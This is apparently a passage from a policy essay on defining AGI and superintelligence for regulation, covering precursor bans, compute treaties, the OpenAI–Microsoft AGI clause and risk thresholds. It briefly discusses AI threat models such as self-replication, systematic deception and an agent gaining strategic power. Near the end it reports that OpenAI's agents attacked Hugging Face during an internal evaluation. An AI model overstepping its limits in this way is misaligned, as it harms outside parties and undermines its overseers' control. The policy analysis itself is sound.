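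The EU AI Act already prohibits some AI, such as systems for social scoring, but the lawyer thinks it would be a poor model for an AGI ban. The Act forbids companies to sell, deploy or use these systems, but not to build them, and the usual penalty is a fine after the violation. That may be enough for social scoring, which harms people only once someone uses it, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe from inside the laboratory.

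The lawyer would instead ban measurable precursors, meaning the abilities that make the catastrophe possible. The post's examples, which are only illustrations, are autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. The model is nuclear arms control, which works with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. (The comparison is a little loose. The first two figures are amounts that international inspectors use as benchmarks, and the missile figure comes from voluntary export controls, so none of the three is a treaty ban.)

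This proposal would turn a ban on AGI into a list of critical capabilities, which are difficult to test for. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but the result of a test for self-replication depends on the tools the model has, how well other computers are protected and how hard the testers try. OpenAI left self-replication out of its tracked categories because it did not yet meet the company's conditions, which include that the danger can be measured by tests.

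Strict liability for precursors could also discourage testing. If the law prohibits the ability itself, a company that finds it in testing has already broken the law. A ban of this kind would need to make testing compulsory, or protect developers who report what they find and stop development.

### Compute limits and red lines

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely, but it does so by limiting compute. Signatories would not have to agree on whether a particular model was superintelligent, because inspectors would look at chips and training runs.

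Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the drafters of a treaty like this deliberately set limits with a wide margin, which would also stop many harmless models. They acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away will reasonably find those costs too high.

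A fixed limit would also weaken as training methods improve, like the compute thresholds in statutes. The treaty would have to either lower the limit over time or restrict research into better training methods as well.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates and former heads of state signed in September 2025, by contrast concerns dangerous uses and behaviours rather than a kind of system. A red line against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, for instance, would apply to both a superintelligence and a simple program from the 1980s. Such red lines would also leave a company free to build a superintelligence that had not yet crossed any of them.

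The proposals differ most in what an inspector would have to check, and when:

| Proposal | What it aims to prevent | What an inspector would check | Could it stop a training run in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |
| Aguirre's essay | AGI and superintelligence | Compute for the caps; the three properties for liability | Yes, through the caps |
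| Ban on precursors | AI that could cause extinction | Specific abilities | Usually not, because testers need a model |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Superintelligence | Compute | Yes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Dangerous uses and behaviours | What people do with a system, or what it does | Only if a line covers building the system |

Aguirre also relies on compute, proposing hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Both he and the MIRI researchers name a kind of system to prevent, then use compute as a proxy because they have no direct test that works before such a system exists.

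### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had more freedom than lawmakers to define AGI. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so they could use any definition they both accepted. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how their agreement changed.

In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which defined it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, until October 2025 only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI therefore controlled a decision from which it stood to gain.

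In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test measures profits rather than intelligence, a narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertising might pass, while a system that matched humans at everything but earned little would fail.

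The test was still partly a matter of judgement, even though an amount of money looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". The test depended on what the systems were able to earn, so the companies could have disagreed about a forecast long before OpenAI made the profits.

OpenAI (2025) announced the next version on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The declaration would have less effect than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, access it would otherwise keep through 2030.

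The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. Even two companies with an agreed definition of AGI used compute when they needed a limit that applied before AGI was declared.

The panel made the decision fairer but left the test unclear, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement what standard the experts would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition had not changed. They then dropped the condition. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, and Willison both concluded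 that the AGI clause was gone.

| Version | Who decided | Test | What followed from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Publicly, only the charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights ended |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | Reportedly, ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights ended |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not published | Revenue sharing and research rights ended |
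| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing; the terms run to fixed dates |

OpenAI said the final change was needed for simplicity and greater predictability. A little over four months later, it released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president suggested that people might look back on the model as AGI. Under the October agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent that question to the panel, and a large stream of payments would have depended on the answer. By September 2026, his remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

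### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

The word "superintelligence" became harder to use in law in September 2026, when the US government began applying it to all AI. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the order explains that today's frontier systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the older term.

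The new term covers more than those systems. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now it means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so a spam filter counts as "super intelligence" in federal usage. The order does not change any statute or impose duties on companies.

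On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page, voluntary document with four layers of oversight: internal company controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

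Superintelligence is in the accord's title, but the commitments concern companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Arnold & Porter's summary mentions no definition of "super intelligence". The internal controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking systems unintentionally. The title therefore refers to a general property, while the working term usually means the most capable models of the day, and the listed risks are much like those in company frameworks. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody has yet had to decide which models it covers.

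After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States says both sides agreed to the term, but Beijing's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names suggest that the governments have no shared definition of superintelligence. They can hold talks without one, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would have to define it.

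Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the law. Trump has also tried to spread the term beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported in late November that he expected the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, to make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

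Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Its reported charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Those incidents would trigger the duty, so no one would have to decide which systems are superintelligent.

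Others still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes it as models that exceed human-level intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such proposals may get more attention once the Democrats control both houses of Congress in January, though Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

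A ban on "superintelligence" that relied on the executive branch's current meaning would prohibit spam filters, so any such bill has to include its own definition. If it borrowed the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, Congress would have to choose between "most" and "essentially all".

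## Why keep the distinction if the boundary is unclear?

Some definitions of advanced AI mention both a general property and a dangerous capability, and a few properties, such as autonomy and long-range planning, are hard to place in either group. These unclear cases may be a reason to stop distinguishing essence-based definitions from risk-based ones.

In an appendix to his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas writes that essence-based terms, such as AGI and human-level AI, overlap significantly and that people often use them interchangeably. In the main text, he writes that rival names for the field of AI governance also overlap in practice, though he thinks they are worth distinguishing. Neither remark is about the boundary between essence-based and risk-based definitions.

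Maas concludes that the risk-based approach "may be the most promising ground" for regulatory definitions of advanced AI. He adds that some risk-based terms suit this purpose better than others, and that many still need clearer meanings and workable tests. He does not tell researchers to stop using essence-based terms. He expects different terms to suit different people, although he thinks the field may eventually have to commit to fewer of them.

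### Vague boundaries and combined conditions

A heap of sand is still a heap after someone removes one grain. If we apply this principle often enough, it seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and they disagree about how to solve it. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Others think that statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, or that truth comes in degrees. On all of these views, a lorryload of sand is a heap and one grain is not.

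The boundary is also unclear for planning. The ability to plan five minutes ahead is an ordinary general property, while the ability to plan and run a secret five-year campaign to take over a government is much closer to a critical capability. No exact length of time separates the two, but they are still different, and neither is much like designing toxins.

Most of the hard cases in Maas's lists combine conditions of both kinds and are not vague in this sense. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, must have powerful skills, make plans and understand power. Two requirements can appear together and still be easy to tell apart, as when a hospital advertises for a nurse who speaks Welsh. It therefore helps to sort the individual conditions in a definition instead of the whole definition. In Executive Order 14110's description, only one clause concerned danger, and the others concerned the model's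 form or training.

Vagueness also matters less in a classification than in a law. If Maas put "artificial capable intelligence" under the wrong heading, a few readers would look for it in the wrong table. But a company may not know whether it has to report a model to the government if the law doesn't define "frontier model" clearly.

Legislators can deal with some of this vagueness without a perfect definition. Maas explains that a legal definition can mark the limits of a word's ordinary meaning, extend it, narrow it, or do several of these. For example, a statute could define "frontier model" to include any model that passes a stated test of hacking skill. The term would then cover even a small, specialised model that passes, without settling what "frontier" means in general.

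American law also contains vague terms that have lasted for decades. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), LawAI expects disputes over such language when agencies apply it to technology its drafters could not have foreseen. A vague term can still work in law, but since *Loper Bright* a court usually has to settle the borderline cases, and companies may wait years for a ruling.

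### Replacing a vague term with a better one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a particular purpose. He called this explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was "fish", which in ordinary speech once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left whales out, because the remaining animals had more in common.

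These requirements help explain what is wrong with some attempts to define AGI. The 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit as its test. That test was fairly exact but had little to do with what most people mean by AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' score is much closer to the ordinary idea, but it is far from simple. OpenAI's biological threshold, "meaningful" help to a novice, is very close to what people fear, but it is not exact.

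P. F. Strawson objected that a philosopher who replaces a concept has changed the subject instead of answering the original question. This is a serious problem for AGI, because if a company announces that its model has passed an exact test it chose, people who wondered whether machines now match human beings will still not know. The objection is weaker against a critical capability. A regulator who wants to prevent poisonings only needs a test that picks out the systems that would help a poisoner, even if it doesn't capture everything people mean by "dangerous".

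Maas similarly thinks that the vagueness of a contested term is a reason to try to clarify it, and that the attempt will either improve the term or show that nobody can fix it.

It is hard to know when to write a definition into law. Maas describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people do not understand a technology's effects well enough early in its development to choose the right concepts, but writing the wrong ones into law can cause serious problems. He cites American laws on drones and self-driving cars from the early 2010s. Their definitions covered too much or too little, which made some of the laws inefficient and led legislators to repeal others.

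The argument from vagueness has a limit, because a distinction that people can rarely apply is not worth keeping. One way to find out is to have two readers independently label 100 conditions as essence-based or risk-based. If each uses both labels equally often, they will agree on about 50 by chance. Statisticians use a measure called Cohen's kappa to express how much better than chance the agreement is:

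*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the readers agree on 90 conditions, *κ* is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8, which would be a good result. If they agree on only 60, *κ* is 0.2, and the labels would depend more on the reader than on the definition. Someone could easily run this test on the 101 definitions in Maas's review.

### Different questions need different evidence

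The best argument for keeping the distinction is that the two kinds of definition serve different purposes. An essence-based definition helps someone who wants to know how much a system can do, often in comparison with people, while a risk-based definition helps someone who wants to know which harm the system makes possible.

The choice of definition can change what people conclude from the same facts. Murdick and colleagues, whose work Maas cites, found that the definition of AI research affects which measures people use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead. Similarly, commentators disagreed about whether Astra was AGI, while OpenAI concluded that it was Critical for cybersecurity. A government could respond to Astra's hacking ability before anyone settles whether it is AGI.

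The two questions also require different evidence. Testers can refute a strong claim of generality, such as "this system can do every cognitive task that people can", with one clear failure, but the claim covers so many tasks that they can never finish proving it. One success is enough to prove that a system has a dangerous capability, while no number of failures rules it out. For example, if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of revealing a hidden ability, 20 attempts will all miss it about 12% of the time.

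It is therefore reasonable to put the burden of proof in different places. People can withhold the name "AGI" until someone has good evidence for it, and usually nothing terrible follows if they are slow. With a dangerous capability, waiting for proof may mean waiting for the attack. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it still could not rule out that the model was Critical. (The contrast is weaker for loose definitions of AGI. If AGI only has to perform satisfactorily on a broad range of tasks, a single failure refutes nothing.)

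### Different mistakes and different remedies

A rule based on general ability can miss narrow systems, and if it refers to AGI, regulators may wait for a milestone nobody agrees on. A rule based on critical capabilities misses dangers that are not on its list. A regulator who uses both rules can catch some of what each would miss alone.

How much using both rules helps depends on whether they miss the same systems. Suppose one rule misses 30% of dangerous systems and the other misses 20%. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 6% of dangerous systems escape both rules. But if the weaker rule also misses every system that the better one misses, 20% still escape, and the regulator gains nothing over using the better rule alone. Both rules would miss a narrow tool with a danger that nobody has listed.

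The remedies differ too. In November 2023, LawAI recommended to a US Senate forum that Congress hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for particular harms, namely attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also recommended requiring developers to test for unexpected abilities, monitor their models after release, and fix or withdraw any that pose a continuing risk.

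Legislators cannot use a list of known dangers to decide which systems are subject to the duty to look for unexpected abilities, because the duty is meant to find dangers missing from the list. They have to pick out those systems in some other way, such as by generality, size or novelty. LawAI also proposed stricter duties in advance for harms that would be hard to contain or repair, and rapid detection and correction for other harms. To apply that advice, a legislator has to know which harm she is dealing with, not just that a system is general.

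The same is true of the generalist that takes over half the country's office work. A filter that stops it from explaining poisons would not help the workers it displaces, who may need retraining or financial support. Because no single skill causes the job losses, blocking one skill would not prevent them.

Some remedies do serve both purposes. Protecting a model's weights from theft reduces every kind of misuse that a theft would make possible, including kinds nobody has thought of. The argument from remedies is therefore weaker for security than for liability or jobs policy.

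### What happens when a law runs the questions together

The EU AI Act is an example of how a law can fail to cover a danger when it ties that danger too closely to a type of model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act makes a conceptual error by limiting systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older models pose many of the same kinds of risk. The paper concludes that a risk can still count under the Act if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models, but not if it is roughly the same in less advanced ones, even if it is high in absolute terms.

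Suppose a typical older model and a typical advanced model would each lead to €50 million of fraud a year. Hacking with the older model would cause €2 million of damage a year, and hacking with the advanced model would cause €50 million. Fraud and hacking would be equally harmful in the advanced model, but only hacking would be a systemic risk. If less advanced models later became just as good at hacking, hacking would no longer be a systemic risk, even though it was causing more damage.

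Regulators do have a reason to focus on what new models add, since restricting a new model achieves little if an older one can do the same damage. OpenAI's "net new" condition serves the same purpose, but its baseline is fixed at 2021, whereas the Act's baseline is less advanced models and moves as they improve.

A drafter could avoid the problem by separating the two questions. She could use general ability to decide which models a developer must examine, then require the developer to address every serious danger in those models, even if older models pose it too.

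### Danger without AGI

The distinction is also worth keeping because severe harm may not require AGI. Maas notes that people who worry about critical capabilities often do not assume that a system is general. For example, military AI might contribute to nuclear escalation, and existing systems may already strengthen authoritarian rule by helping governments monitor their citizens.

The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* makes a similar argument about AI agents that could threaten human survival. It argues that an agent could pose this threat without being AGI under most definitions. For example, an agent that is poor at solving a Rubik's cube by hand can pay or persuade someone to solve it. This weakness might keep the agent from qualifying as AGI, but it would hardly make it safer.

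Hendrycks and colleagues treat such workarounds in almost the opposite way. They regard a system that uses one strength to make up for a weakness as less general than it looks. That is the right approach for measuring generality, because the system still lacks the underlying ability. But if the concern is danger, a system that can hire a person to do a task is equivalent to one that can do the task itself.

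The post recommends focusing on abilities that give an agent strategic power in its actual situation, and on controls that limit this power. Strategic power is a borderline case between a general property and a dangerous capability. It draws on a wide range of skills, as generality does, but it matters because of the harm it could do. It also depends partly on the agent's surroundings, since the same agent would have much less power on an isolated computer than with a bank account and an internet connection. Distinguishing the agent's skills, the possible harm and the surroundings is still useful, because a developer can change the surroundings without retraining the agent.

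The argument shows that severe danger is possible without AGI, but not which will come first. The order also depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues classified the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, so by their lowest standard AGI arrived before OpenAI rated any model Critical for cybersecurity. The order looks quite different by the standard of OpenAI's charter or Aguirre's essay.

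### Are they two ends of one scale?

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer a single scale to two groups. Definitions that require a system to do everything would be at one end, and definitions that require it to do one dangerous thing would be at the other. Hard cases, such as the definition of APS systems, would fall in between.

It is true that definitions differ in breadth by degrees. But narrowing a definition does not bring it any closer to a danger. A drafter could go from all cognitive tasks to board games, and from board games to chess, and end up with a very specific definition of something harmless. She also has to decide why she is choosing these tasks, and that is a separate question:

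| | Tasks chosen as a measure of general ability or skill | Tasks chosen for the harm or change they could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | AGI | AI that can automate all the work needed to speed up science |
| One task | Superhuman chess | Toxin design |

Systems also can't be ranked by both generality and danger on a single scale. If danger were just a high level of general ability, a more general system would always be at least as dangerous as a less general one. But the toxin designer is more dangerous than the generalist, even though it is less general.

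Morris and colleagues come closest to using one framework for both purposes, since theirs is meant to compare models, measure progress and assess risks. But even they use separate levels for performance, generality and autonomy. They also connect risk with how people choose to interact with a system, which they treat as a deployment decision and not simply a result of the system's capabilities.

### Should people stop talking about AGI?

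A more radical proposal is to abandon the best-known essence-based term, AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI often present value judgments as technical matters, such as which abilities count as intelligence and whose performance counts as human. It calls for more democratic and participatory ways to imagine what machine intelligence might become.

In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues go further and describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a technology's generality to postpone decisions about what it should do. They recommend more specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a role for more disciplines and communities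 in choosing them.

This is a strong objection to AGI as a research goal, the purpose for which Maas thinks essence-based definitions work best. A laboratory that aims to "build AGI" has not decided whether it wants to cure diseases or replace office workers. A better definition is less likely to settle the matter because the concept is essentially contested, as Aguilera Briones discusses.

Switching to risk-based terms would not remove the need for value judgements, because someone would still have to decide which harms are severe enough to track and how much of each to accept. OpenAI made such a judgement when it moved persuasion out of its framework. The advantage of a list of dangers is that people can see what is on it and argue about what is missing.

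General systems would also still exist if people stopped using the word "AGI", and lawmakers would need a term for them. The EU already uses "general-purpose AI model". In public debate, "AGI" still helps distinguish companies that are trying to match the full range of human abilities from those that only want to improve a product. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends different terms for different contexts. Under that approach, legislators can leave "AGI" out of a statute, and voters can still use the word when they ask a laboratory why it wants to build AGI.

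### Setting limits on risk itself

Another objection to capability thresholds is that they do not measure what people care about. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

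Suppose 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 2% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with a certain model's help. If all of them can use the model, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 5 a year. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from getting its help, the number rises only to 1.4. The model has the same capability in both cases, so it would reach the same capability threshold, but the safeguards cut the added risk by 90%.

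But nobody knows how many groups will try. If the number could be anywhere from 5 to 500, the model without safeguards could add anywhere from 0.4 to 40 successes a year. A company could therefore meet almost any risk threshold by assuming a low enough number. Testers can at least try to measure the increase in the success rate from 2% to 10%, although trials with novices show that even this is hard.

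Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. That would fill a gap Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks, almost none of which state how much harm the company will tolerate.

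Risk thresholds therefore support capability thresholds more than they compete with them. They also don't determine which systems to examine. A company cannot estimate the risk of every program it writes, so it still needs a way to choose which ones to assess, and general ability is one possible criterion.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Both kinds of definition describe an AI system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers focus instead on the companies that develop the most powerful systems. For example, a law could apply to a company because of how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than to a model because of its training compute.

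The approach has some clear advantages. A company's spending is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and a company is less likely than a model to move in and out of the law's scope every few months. Much of the danger also depends on things that aren't specific to one model, such as how well a company guards its weights, whether employees can report problems, and what the company does with models it never releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a law that applied only once a model went on sale would have come too late.

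California, New York and Illinois have already adopted part of this approach, because the main duties in their laws depend on a developer's revenue as well as a model's training compute.

A law based on spending would treat the hypothetical hacking model differently than most existing laws do. It could cover the model, despite its low training compute and mediocre results on most tasks, if a large AI company had trained it, but not if a small start-up had. The law would probably not cover the biological model either, because a laboratory can train it for a small fraction of what a leading AI company spends.

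Regulating companies also requires deciding what they should do. If they have to look for dangerous capabilities, the law or the company must specify which capabilities count and how to test for them. A duty to prepare for systems that can replace most workers requires someone to describe such systems by their general abilities. And a small laboratory with one deadly tool will not be covered by the law unless another rule applies to it because of what the tool can do.
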